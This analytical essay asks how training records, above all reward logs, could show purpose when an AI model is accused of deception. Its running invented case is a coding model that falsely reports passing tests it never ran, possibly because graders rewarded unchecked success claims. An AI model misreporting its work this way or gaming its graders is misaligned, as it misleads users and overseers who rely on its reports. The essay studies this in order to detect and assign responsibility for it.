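# Training records as evidence of purpose when an AI system is accused of deception

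## Deception, purpose and the records of training

A training record is any stored trace of how a developer trained an AI model: the data, the rules that scored the model's outputs, the scores themselves, the settings, the intermediate copies of the model, and the developer's notes. These records matter when a model is accused of deception because most people use the word to mean misleading someone on purpose, not just saying something false. A tribunal can question an accused person and any colleagues who heard the plan. But a model's explanation of its own answer is only another output of the same system, so evidence of purpose has to come from somewhere else, and the model's training history is an obvious place to look.

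In an invented case, an evaluator is checking a coding model before a bank adopts it. She gives the model a faulty payments program and asks it to repair the fault, run the program's 40 tests and report back. The model edits a few lines and reports that all 40 tests pass. She approves the repair. A week later she reads the session's command log and finds that the model never ran any of the tests. She runs them herself, and two fail. The bank complains under a rule that forbids AI systems to deceive, and a tribunal must decide whether the report was deception or error.

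Everyone agrees that the report was false, but they disagree about what caused it. During training, a grading program may have read only the model's final message and given more points to messages that reported passing tests, so the model could earn the points without doing the work. The model may instead have learned from example answers by programmers who had run their tests outside the transcript and always ended by saying so. Or the session may have grown so long that the model could no longer process its early steps and filled the gap with a likely sentence. The evaluator would have read the same words in each case.

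### Two definitions of deception

What the bank has to prove depends on how the rule defines deception. In *AI Deception*, a survey of systems that had learned to deceive, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) say that a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to something other than truth. Because it is unclear whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, they look for a regular pattern of false beliefs that goes together with some outcome in the system's training or functioning, rather than for a wish to mislead.

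Under a rule worded this way, one false report proves little. The bank would need to show many sessions in which the model claimed to have run tests that it had not run. It would also need the training record to connect this pattern to an outcome that training promoted, though it would not have to show that the model wanted anything.

Park and colleagues define deception broadly. They count the imitation of text among the outcomes other than truth, so their definition covers a model that regularly repeats a misconception from its training data, and would also cover a coding model that had merely picked up a closing line from honest programmers. A developer would object that this ignores the difference between deceiving people and learning from unsuitable examples. The objection seems right for a rule that assigns blame but weaker for one that only triggers safeguards, and Park and colleagues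 wrote their definition with risk in mind.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a tighter functional definition in a survey with the same main title, *AI Deception*. They define deception as a model sending a signal that leads the receiver to form a belief that departs from the model's own, and to act reasonably on that belief in a way that brings the model an actual or potential gain. To tell deception from hallucination (the usual word for a model's fabrications), they look for three observable signs. The signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the model rises. It recurs in similar situations and grows stronger over time. It also changes what the receiver believes and does, which an investigator can check with controlled interventions. To look for the first sign in the case of the false test report, an investigator would compare sessions in which a claim of passing tests earns approval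 with sessions in which it earns nothing. A fabrication that only occasionally happens to please a user would not qualify. However, saying that the receiver's belief departs from the model's own credits the model with a belief, which the functional approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

The main alternative is to define deception by intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) ties intent to the reason an agent chose its action. An agent intends to cause outcome *o* by action *a* if some other action *a′* would be just as good for the agent, were *a′* also guaranteed to bring about *o*. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob could have the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway,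 he would still want the fire just as much, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

An earlier paper by Ward and three co-authors built this kind of intent into a definition of deception. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it, one agent deceives another about a proposition if

1. the first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision,
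2. the second agent believes the proposition, and it is false, and
3. the first agent does not believe the proposition.

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) apply the definition to a small game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its type, but its opponent does not and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 points if it is not attacked, and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is to defend if strong and to retreat if weak. The opponent's best policy is to attack only when it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore earns 1 point by retreating honestly and 2 by bluffing with a defence, so it bluffs. If the opponent's decision were fixed so that it never attacked, the honest retreat would earn 3 points and the bluff would still earn 2. Because the weak signaller would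 then do better by retreating, its reason for bluffing was to prevent an attack. The opponent also falsely believes that the signaller is strong, and the signaller does not believe this, so the bluff meets all the conditions of the definition.

The same steps apply to the coding model. The proposition is that the tests ran and passed, and the alternative action is an honest report that they did not run. Suppose the evaluator had been certain to approve the repair even after the honest report. If the honest report would then have served the model just as well, the model made the false report to win approval. This is likely if training rewarded reports that a grader accepted. If the model had only copied a habit from its examples, it would have written the closing line even with approval guaranteed, and the evaluator's false belief would be a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. In that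 case, the model deceived the evaluator under Park and colleagues' definition, provided it did this regularly, but not under the definition by intent.

Two refinements matter for a tribunal. First, Ward and colleagues treat the necessary steps toward an intended outcome as intended too. In their example, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to acquire the beans. If approval depended on the evaluator's believing that the tests had run, then a model that intended to get approval also intended the false belief, and the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model intended only the approval. Second, an agent may act for several reasons, none of them enough alone. If the false report brought both approval and a shorter session, the test is to find the smallest set of outcomes that together would have made honesty just as good.

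The phrase "just as good for the agent" is hard to apply to a trained model. In the game, the researchers set the points themselves, but an investigator has to infer what is good for a trained model from its behaviour under changed conditions or from the scores used to train it. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their account of an agent's subjective intent when the agent is robustly optimal and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility, which are strong assumptions to make about a language model.

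The labels do not help much either. Starace and colleagues call the intent-based definition "functional" because investigators can apply it using behaviour alone, even though its first condition requires intent. A rule that used the term "functional deception" would leave unclear whether anyone had to prove intent.

### Red lines on deception

The wording matters just as much in proposals for international red lines, which are flat prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of AI. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading AI scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. It states that no AI system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the statement's other red lines, which cover self-replication and self-improvement,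 power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks.

This text does not mention purpose. The words "able to" make the question one of capability, and "consistently" requires a pattern. IDAIS also makes developers responsible for showing in advance that their systems will not cross the lines. A regulator could enforce such a rule without searching reward logs for a motive. But the rule is too narrow to cover the bank's case, because the bank's evaluator is neither the model's designer nor a regulator, and a false report about a payments program does not concern weapons or self-replication.

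The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a closed session of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Among the unacceptable risks that participants raised, though without full consensus, was deceptive behaviour "due to hidden objectives". Under a rule against such behaviour, an accuser would have to prove both the objective and its concealment. Participants noted that current monitoring tools may fail to detect a system that behaves one way under test and pursues other goals in the background. The red lines they then discussed for loss of control include a ban on covert coordination between AI systems but no general ban on deception.

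*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests a way to draft such a rule. Drafters identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them until a test can show whether a system will cross the line. The false test report would make a useful case study, since it stays in the grey area until someone decides whether purpose matters. Legislators face the same choice when they word binding law, as in the European Union's ban on certain manipulative and deceptive techniques.

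### Three meanings of purpose

A rule that does require purpose must also specify whose purpose, or what kind. "Purpose" can mean what the developer wanted the model to do. It can also mean what training selected for, which is the effect that led training to favour one type of output over others. If that effect also explains why the output exists now, philosophers call it the output's selected function. Finally, "purpose" can mean what the model aims at when it answers, if it aims at anything.

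Starace and colleagues judge intent by an algorithm's design. In their view, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure, and a developer's ignorance of the deceptive function is no excuse. This approach suits a trained model less well than an algorithm that somebody wrote rule by rule. The same paper discusses models that adopted deceptive strategies although no researcher had made deception an objective.

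Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the alliance-making board game *Diplomacy*, had different purposes in different senses of the word. Meta wanted a largely honest partner, so its developers trained the system on a "truthful" subset of the data and trained it to send messages that matched its planned moves. Park and colleagues argue that its conduct nevertheless served the goal of winning. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend that sea, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack. In another game, a human player asked where Cicero had been during a ten-minute outage, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues explain even this reply by the goal of winning, since it could build trust. But people write such things to each other, and a system that learned from human conversation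 may have produced a plausible reply with no further aim. On that reading, Meta wanted honesty, training favoured winning play, and the model aimed in that message only at a natural answer.

Training records are the most direct evidence of what training selected for, because they contain the scores and choices that did the selecting. They are weaker evidence of anything else. A design document that requires truthful reports proves that the coding model's developer wanted them, but not that the grading program gave them more points. Even a complete log of points does not establish the model's present aim. A model that earned points for accepted reports might now seek acceptance or a quick end to the session, or it might simply write what such reports usually contain. To choose among these explanations, an investigator has to test the model itself, for instance by changing what it would gain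 from the false report.

### The stages of training and the records they leave

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, the model starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It predicts the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing and code, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right fragment more likely. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate a much smaller set of example answers.

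In preference training, a rater (a person or another model) compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on these preference pairs moves the model toward the chosen answers, either directly or through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' choices. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a reward signal scores each complete attempt, called a rollout. The algorithm then makes higher-scored rollouts more likely. For a coding model, the reward signal might be a program that runs the tests, a grading model that reads the final message, or a mixture.

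Every stage of training can leave settings, dated notes and checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters). The other records differ from stage to stage.

| Stage | Record it leaves | What an investigator of the false test report would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text and code, or a list of their sources; filtering rules; the proportions of the mixture | How often phrases like "all tests pass" occur, and in what surroundings |
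| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers; their authors or the model that wrote them; instructions to the writers | Examples that claim a test run but show no command for one |
| Preference training | Preference pairs; guidelines for raters; the reward model, if there is one | Pairs in which a confident report beat an honest admission |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks; the code or instructions of the grader; rollouts and their scores | Whether the grader could see the command log, and what false reports scored |

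The records from preference training and reinforcement learning include outputs that were rejected or scored poorly, which the earlier records mostly lack. A tribunal can compare a rejected answer with the chosen one, or a low-scoring rollout with a high-scoring one, and ask what made the difference. A pretraining collection or a set of example answers contains only what the model learned to imitate. The developer may have selected the example answers by generating many candidates and keeping the best, but evidence of that selection survives only if the developer also kept the discarded candidates.

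In practice the stages overlap and repeat. A developer may return to fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. It may also take its example answers from an older model. In that case, the habit of reporting tests that never ran could have begun in the older model's training, and another company may hold the records of that training.

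## When a history of selection gives an output a purpose

A high score in a training log doesn't give an output a purpose unless something connects what training rewarded in the past with what the output is for now. Philosophers of biology have worked on a similar connection since the 1970s, because people say that hearts are for pumping blood although nobody designed them. One influential answer, the etiological account of function ("etiology" means causal history), holds that a thing's function is the past effect that explains why the thing is there.

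### Functions that come from history

Larry Wright was the first philosopher to defend the account in detail, in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his formula as follows. The function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

In the bank's case, X is the false test report and Z is the reader's false belief. The report clearly had this consequence, since the evaluator believed it. It is harder to show that the report is there because it misleads. Her belief came after training had ended, so it cannot explain why the model writes such reports. An accuser has to look at the judges that scored the model's outputs during training, and show that their mistakes helped to produce the habit. (A judge, in this sense, may be a person, a reward model or a grading program.)

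Wright's formula is too broad. If a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, so by the formula, letting the current through is the grip's function. Similarly, a language model can get stuck on a phrase because each repetition makes the next more likely, but nobody would say that the phrase is for repeating itself. Wright later required the effect to be a "virtue", which in biology means an adaptive effect. Other philosophers dropped his first condition, under which it is unclear how anything could malfunction, and required a history of selection instead.

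Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a rough version of the definition of a proper function from her 1984 book. An item has a function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists because they did it. It also has F if it comes from a device that has F as its own function and normally achieves F by producing items of this kind. The second condition fits an AI model's test reports more naturally, because a new report is not literally a copy of an old one. If training built up some mechanism inside the model because the mechanism's reports won approval from misled judges, then misleading readers is a function of that mechanism, and each new report inherits that function.

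Millikan bases function on history because a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A broken can opener is still for opening cans, and a mating display that attracts no mate was still for attracting one. By the same reasoning, a false report could have the function of misleading even if the evaluator had checked the command log and believed none of it. A rule based on selected function could therefore cover failed attempts to deceive. Millikan also distinguishes having a function from functioning *as* something. A rock can function as a paperweight without being for that, and a false report can deceive someone without having that purpose.

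Karen Neander's 1991 definition, written for physiology, is stricter. An organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. The definition separates the genes, which selection passes on, from the organ, which performs the function. In AI training, the parameters, which carry over to the next round, correspond to the genes, and the outputs, which judges score, correspond to the organ.

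Millikan and Neander disagree about what sort of definition this is, and the disagreement could matter to a tribunal. Millikan offers a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H₂O, and says it can also be read as a definition of "purpose", whatever ordinary speakers have in mind. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, objects to resting the account on a rejection of conceptual analysis, the study of what people mean by their terms. Tribunals often give the words of a rule their ordinary meaning, so a developer could argue that nobody ordinarily means "selected effect" by "purpose". Legislators can avoid this argument by writing the history of selection into the rule. They would still have to decide whether to attach blame, since a function in this sense is a descriptive fact and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

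### Selection for and selection of

A history of selection can easily mislead an investigator, because the property that was selected for can occur together with others. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with his young son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs with holes in them. The biggest holes are at the top, so shaking the cylinder sends the smallest balls to the bottom. If the smallest balls are also the only green ones, only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, because a ball gets through the holes by being small. *From Toys to Games*, a paper on natural selection, connects the toy to pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. Two traits can then evolve together even though only one of them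 helps the organism survive.

The coding model's false reports also had several properties at once. They contained the words "all tests pass", they sounded confident, and they gave their reader a false belief. To find out which property earned the points, an investigator can change what the judge sees. The scores below are invented.

| Final message | Judge reads only the message | Judge also reads the command log |
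|---|---|---|
| True claim that all tests passed | 10 | 10 |
| False claim that all tests passed | 10 | 0 |
| Admission that no tests ran | 2 | 2 |

Here the false claim received 10 points because the judge believed it, and received none once the judge had the log. This is good evidence that training selected for misleading the judge.

Suppose the judge is a short program that searches the message for the word "pass". The log doesn't affect the score, so the false claim earns 10 points either way. Training has then selected for a word, and the falsehood only accompanied it, like the green paint. The scores did mislead the developer, who wanted working repairs, but the developer's false belief played no part in producing them. It would therefore not help the bank much if an accuser argued that the program stood in for the developer.

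The reply succeeds only if the developer's mistake affected the points, for instance because the developer read the reports and adjusted the program to favour them.

A grading model falls between the person and the word search because it is unclear whether it believes anything. The comparison in the table works either way. If the grading model gives the false report a lower score when it also receives the log, then the report earned the extra points because the log was missing, and the grading model can be called "misled" in that limited sense.

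### Whether training is selection

Natural selection needs variants, a reason some do better, and a way for the better ones to persist. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models undergo a form of artificial selection, because parameter settings that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive training. It says the crucial disanalogy is that mutations are random, while the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce error. The etiological account can still apply, because it depends on why a thing persisted, and a directed change can persist because of its effect just as a random one can.

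The more important question is which effect of an output caused it to be selected. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, an output scores well by matching an example, and the score doesn't depend on any reader's reaction. Imitation alone therefore cannot select a report for misleading anyone, but a developer can, by choosing the examples for their effect on a judge.

Reinforcement learning is much closer to the biological case. The model makes several attempts at the same task, partly at random, so there are real variants to compare. Suppose, as a simplification, that training could adjust the probability of each kind of report separately. The change in the probability *p* of one kind is then

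change in *p* = *η* × *p* × (*r* − *r̄*),

where *r* is its score, *r̄* is the average score over all attempts, and *η* sets the size of the step. Biologists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, for types that compete within a population, with fitness in place of the score.

If a model makes true claims in 50% of its attempts, makes false claims in 20% and admits failure in 30%, its average score from the judge that reads only the message is 7.6. True and false claims both score 2.4 above the average and become more common at the same relative rate, while admissions score 5.6 below it and become rarer. So training favours claiming success over admitting failure, but it does not favour false claims over true ones. If the judge also deducts a point for the time the tests take, a true claim scores 9 and the average drops to 7.1. False claims then score 2.9 above the average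 and true claims only 1.9 above it, so training favours skipping the tests and claiming to have run them.

All of this happens inside a single model, which has no offspring, so Neander's definition excludes it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, other philosophers accept functions that come from learning, and Justin Garson argued in 2011 that selection can occur when some items persist and others do not, even if none of them reproduces. He was thinking of selection among brain structures. One objection is that survival alone does not give something a function. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, but their hardness has no function. This objection need not apply to reinforcement learning, because a rewarded kind of report not only survives but also becomes more common in the next round of attempts.

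Philosophers who use selection to explain how mental states can be about things require that the selecting process not involve intentions. Intentions are themselves mental states about things, so relying on them would make the explanation circular. A tribunal is not trying to explain how mental states can be about things, so the developer's deliberate choice of reward does not matter to the bank's case.

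### Four propositions to prove

From these conditions, an accuser who relies on selected function has four propositions to prove:

1. In training, outputs of this type scored better than the alternatives.
2. They scored better because they misled the judge.
3. That scoring made the model produce such outputs.
4. The deployed model still produces them for that reason.

Selection needs variation, so the comparison of scores has to cover alternatives that the model actually tried. If the coding model never admitted in training that it had skipped the tests, then training never scored an admission. A log full of false reports with 10 points each would then be very weak evidence that training selected false reports over admissions.

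The bank needs a comparison like the one in the table to connect the scores to misled judges. The developer may answer that the bank's evaluator was not one of those judges, and that misleading graders is a different habit from misleading customers. Millikan's idea of a device with a function answers most of this objection. A mechanism that works by giving a false belief to whoever reads the report will also mislead a new reader, as long as the model treats that reader like a grader. A model that could distinguish customers from graders and misled only graders would have sent the bank an honest report.

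The scoring must also have affected the model. Suppose the model made false claims in 30% of the sessions in which it skipped the tests, both before and after reinforcement learning. The habit may come from earlier imitation, and the scores may have done nothing. But a flat rate is also consistent with what biologists call maintenance selection, which keeps removing harmful mutations from a trait that has already spread to the whole population. In the same way, the scoring may have kept the habit from declining. With judges that could read the log, the rate might have fallen to 5%. Counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again with some data or reward changed, could separate the two explanations.

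Even a habit that began as deception may have lost that function by the time of release. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but they no longer have that function. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore tie function to recent selection. Neander and Alex Rosenberg suggest tracing a trait's lineage, dividing it wherever selection for an effect starts or stops, and seeing which segment the trait belongs to. An investigator can do this with a model's checkpoints. If the developer repaired the grader halfway through reinforcement learning, and false reports received no reward from then on, the released model belongs to a segment without selection for misleading. Its occasional false reports are left over from the earlier segment, so the bank's complaint is about an incomplete repair rather than deception.

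A released model whose parameters stay fixed undergoes no further selection. Peter Schwartz suggests that a trait which no longer varies keeps its function as long as it remains useful. By that test, the coding model's habit keeps its function as long as a false report would still win approval.

### To mislead, to please or to score

A developer might accept that training favoured the false reports but deny that it favoured them because they misled, suggesting instead that their function was only to please the judge or score points. The same difficulty arises in teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a mental state is about whatever its selected function relates it to. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concludes that the visual states of fly-catching toads represent small, dark, moving objects. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, says that on this theory a frog's state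 detects flies, so the frog makes an error when it strikes at a pellet. If the state instead represents small, dark, moving objects, striking at a small, dark, moving pellet is not an error. Both descriptions fit a history in which nearly every small, dark, moving thing was a fly. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports a general doubt about whether behaviour and evolutionary history are enough to settle exactly what a state represents.

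Something can have several functions at once if each was the means to the next. A frog's tongue, for example, has the function of catching flies and also of feeding the frog. If the false report scored points by pleasing the judge, and pleased the judge by misleading it, then misleading, pleasing and scoring are all functions of the report. Naming only scoring therefore doesn't help the developer answer the accusation of deception. Ward and colleagues treat intention the same way when they count the necessary steps toward an outcome as intended.

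The developer has a better argument if the points did not depend on a false belief. Perhaps the judge liked confident messages and would have given this one 10 points even with the log open. In that case, the message earned its points by pleasing the judge without misleading it. The records can settle this if some training tasks separated pleasing the judge from misleading it, for example because the judge happened to have the log. If no tasks did, the history fits both descriptions equally well, and an investigator has to experiment on the judge or the model.

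Some of the indeterminacy is harmless. It may never be possible to tell whether the output's function was to make graders believe that tests had passed or to make any reader believe that the work was finished. Both involve a false belief, so a rule against deception would treat them alike.

### Identical models with different histories

Millikan imagines an exact double of a person that forms by accident from scattered molecules. The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1987 version is known as Swampman. Because the double has no history of selection, Millikan accepts that its heart is not for pumping blood. The heart merely looks as if it had a purpose, as fool's gold looks like gold. She adds that nothing so complex has ever existed without the right history, so in practice a thing's present features are a reliable sign of its functions.

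Her reply works less well for a short false sentence than for a heart. Several causes can produce the same false report, so two models may behave alike in every examined session and still have different histories. A rule based on selected function would classify one model's report as deception and the other's as error. That distinction is acceptable for assigning blame, since the law distinguishes intended from accidental injuries of the same severity. It makes little sense for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because the next customer faces the same risk from both.

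Some philosophers would relax the requirement for a history of selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents Nicholas Shea's theory as a response to Swampman that drops many of the classical view's evolutionary commitments. However, a tribunal has less need for training records when it applies a theory that relies more on a system's present organisation.

Unlike an accidental double, a copy of a model's parameter file inherits the history of the original. On Millikan's account, inheritance can also pass through imitation. Suppose that an older model learned to write false reports because they misled its judges, and that the developer used those reports as example answers for a new model. No judge ever rewarded the new model for misleading anyone, but its reports arguably have the same function, since they reproduce the earlier ones and exist because those misled judges.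 If a model instead learned the closing line from honest programmers, whose reports told readers about tests that had really run, the line's inherited function is to inform, and the false report in the bank's case is a malfunction. The developer could then use this history to explain the report as an error.

### By-products and new uses

Suppose the judges cared mainly about short sessions. Skipping the tests saves time, and the claim that the tests passed may just be the usual way to end a message. To find out, an investigator would look for short sessions that ended with an admission that the tests were skipped. If those sessions scored just as well, the misleading claim was a by-product. American courts make a similar distinction in discrimination cases when they consider whether a legislature acted because of a harmful effect or merely in spite of it.

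By-products are probably common in AI training, because a model's outputs all depend on the same parameters. The replicator equation did not include this dependence. When training rewards one habit, it can strengthen another in tasks where no judge scored it, much as selection for one effect of a gene can spread the gene's other effects. OpenAI investigated a harmless case in which its models kept mentioning goblins. A habit of false reporting that arose this way could do as much damage as a selected one, but it would not have the function of misleading.

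A by-product or a borrowed phrase can acquire a function later. Suppose the coding model learned its closing line from honest programmers, and a judge without access to the log then kept rewarding the line in sessions where no tests had run. The false uses would have persisted because they misled the judge. An innocent origin is therefore not a complete defence, and an investigator has to trace the habit through every later stage of training.

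After release, a dishonest contractor might choose the model because its reports reassure clients. The contractor then has a deceptive purpose, and the reports function as deceptions in the scheme, but training did not favour them for that role. If the contractor then trained the model to produce the kinds of reports that brought in payments, a new history of selection would begin, and the contractor would be responsible for it.

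### Whether a model's functions reach beyond text

The four propositions require only a judge, a score and a change in the model, but some definitions of deception require more. Ward and colleagues' definition applies only if the deceiver does not believe what it conveys, and Chen and colleagues compare the receiver's belief with the model's own. It is hard to see how a model could meet either condition unless something inside it is about the tests themselves, not just the words people use for them. Philosophers disagree about whether training can bring this about.

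In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They accept that a language model's immediate function is to predict the next fragment of text, but argue that training can select internal states for further functions that depend on how the world is.

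Preference training is their clearest case. In their example, judges always choose the more accurate answer, and the internal states that survive training are the ones that help the model get facts right. Such a state can fail and still have that function, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. A model that sometimes fabricates can therefore still represent the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more cautious argument about pretraining, based on a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from transcripts alone. Researchers found an encoding of the board inside the model. When they changed a disc in this encoding from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to have this effect only in limited domains, since few subjects have rules as strict as a board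 game's. An investigator could similarly look for a state in the coding model that encodes whether the tests ran, alter it, and see whether the final report changes.

If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the model could have carried the information that no tests had run while it reported that they had passed. This would considerably strengthen a finding of deception, but it would not prove that the model disbelieved its report, since they explicitly do not attribute knowledge or any conception of truth to the models. Their example also depends on judges who can recognise the truth. If a judge sees only the final message, it rewards what looks true, and training then favours internal states that track what the judge will accept. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that a model's content may be partly or wholly "alien" and fail to match human concepts,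 so a tribunal should be careful before it labels an internal state "the tests did not run".

Training clearly selects how a model processes its inputs, but the theory also requires functions directed at particular things in the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) identifies this as the step in the argument that needs the most support. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that current models have serious trouble meeting the selection-history requirement. It concludes that a pretrained model's internal states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states toward the beliefs people express in texts and ratings.

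This view helps the bank by making it more plausible that training selected for misleading judges, since a model whose states represent what people believe is well suited to producing reports that people will believe. But the bank could no longer say that the model represented the true state of the tests and concealed it. The finding would have to be that the model wrote what a reader would accept, without representing the facts.

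Cojocariu accepts that training involves real selection and asks what outputs are tested against. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so the world tests its behavior directly. A language model's text is tested by a rater who compares it with her own beliefs, and only her score reaches the model. The model's connection to the world therefore depends on hers. Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model to Mars. As they adapt, "outside" comes to mean a lethal vacuum to them, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on texts the settlers have written.

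The objection weakens an accusation of deception less than it weakens the theory it was written against. Reinforcement learning puts the model in contact with only one part of the world, the judge's reaction, at least through the score. A false belief held by the judge can raise that score whether or not the model represents any tests. On Cojocariu's view, the bank could still win under a rule based on what training selected the reports for, but it would lose under a rule that requires the model to have disbelieved its own report.

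## What reward logs can show

A reward log records what a model wrote during reinforcement learning and how each output scored. It bears directly on two of the four propositions an accuser has to prove: that false reports scored better than honest ones, and that they did so by misleading the judge. It is weaker evidence that the scores produced the habit of false reporting, because that depends on how the training algorithm turned scores into changes in the model.

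### From a reward to a change in behaviour

One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes how it works. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a grader gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm compares the rewards within that group. Each answer then has an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

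The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the coding model makes four attempts at one repair task and runs no tests in any of them. One attempt falsely reports that all tests passed and gets an invented reward of 0.9. Two attempts admit that no tests ran and get 0.4 each. The last also admits it, but leaves the repair unfinished and gets 0.3. The mean is 0.5, so the rewards differ from it by 0.4, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.235, gives advantages of about 1.71, −0.43, −0.43 and −0.85, so training pushes the model toward the false report.

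Now suppose the grader also receives the command log and gives the false report 0.3. The mean drops to 0.35 and the standard deviation to 0.05. The false report and the unfinished repair each have an advantage of −1, and the two honest reports each have an advantage of 1.

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, small differences in reward can produce large differences in advantage. In the second group, the best and worst rewards differed by only 0.1, but their advantages differed by 2. A developer therefore can't dismiss a small difference in logged rewards as trivial without looking at the rest of the group. If all four attempts had been false reports with a reward of 0.9, every advantage would have been zero, and the rewards would not have pushed the model in any direction.

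*Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that assigns one advantage to the whole answer, so a false closing line gets the same advantage as the good code above it. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a similar rule for several models working together, which assigns the advantage of a joint attempt to every output that contributed to it. If one model gave another a false report and the team succeeded anyway, training would reinforce the report.

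### What the log has to contain

Reinforcement learning produces a huge number of answers. DeepSeek trained an early version of its model on 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers. A developer that kept only the average reward at each step could plot the model's progress, but nobody could use the plot to compare a false report with an honest one. For that, an investigator needs the following for each answer:

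- the full prompt, including any standing instructions, and the group the answer belonged to
- the full output, including any reasoning and commands
- the score from each component of the reward, and the weight of each component
- the version of the grader, and exactly what it could see
- the formula for the advantage, and the checkpoint that wrote the answer

The component scores matter because a total doesn't show how much each one contributed. *DeepSeek-R1* adds up separate rewards for accuracy, for format and for keeping to one language, and for general questions it uses reward models that judge helpfulness or safety. The safety model scores both the reasoning and the final summary, but the helpfulness model scores only the summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. As a result, the helpfulness score can't reflect whether a summary contradicts the reasoning behind it.

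Logs from other systems need to include different details. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a mixture of tasks in which a router sends each answer to the reward function for its task, so the log has to record which function was used. *C-GRPO* (2026) rescales advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so the same reward can produce a different advantage depending on how the model answered unrelated questions. An investigator who applied the ordinary formula would calculate the wrong advantage.

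### Testing whether false reports scored well because they misled

With such a log, the investigator can select the tasks where the model skipped the tests and reported this honestly in some attempts but not in others. For each task, she subtracts the average reward for honest reports from the average reward for false ones. Comparing reports on the same task keeps easy tasks, which score well whether or not the report is honest, from distorting the result. She then splits the tasks by whether the grader could check the report's claim. The figures below are invented.

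| What the grader could see | Tasks | False report | Honest report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final message only | 600 | 0.82 | 0.41 | +0.41 |
| Final message and command log | 400 | 0.38 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

Over all 1,000 tasks, false reports score about 0.23 higher on average. This supports the bank's claim that training favoured them, but doesn't explain why. The false reports lose their whole lead when the grader can check them, which again suggests that they scored higher because they misled the grader. The honest reports score about the same in both rows, so the grader that can check is not simply harsher. If the difference had dropped only to +0.20, misleading would explain about half of it.

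The developer could object that the two sets of tasks differ. The investigator can answer this by rescoring the stored outputs from the 600 tasks with the same grader, this time giving it the command log. This takes far less compute than retraining a model, but the developer must have kept the old grader. It also doesn't work well for human raters, because their judgment may have changed since they first scored the outputs.

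The false reports may also have come with better repairs, and the repairs may have earned the points. The investigator can test this by replacing the final message in a stored output, leaving the code unchanged, and scoring the output again.

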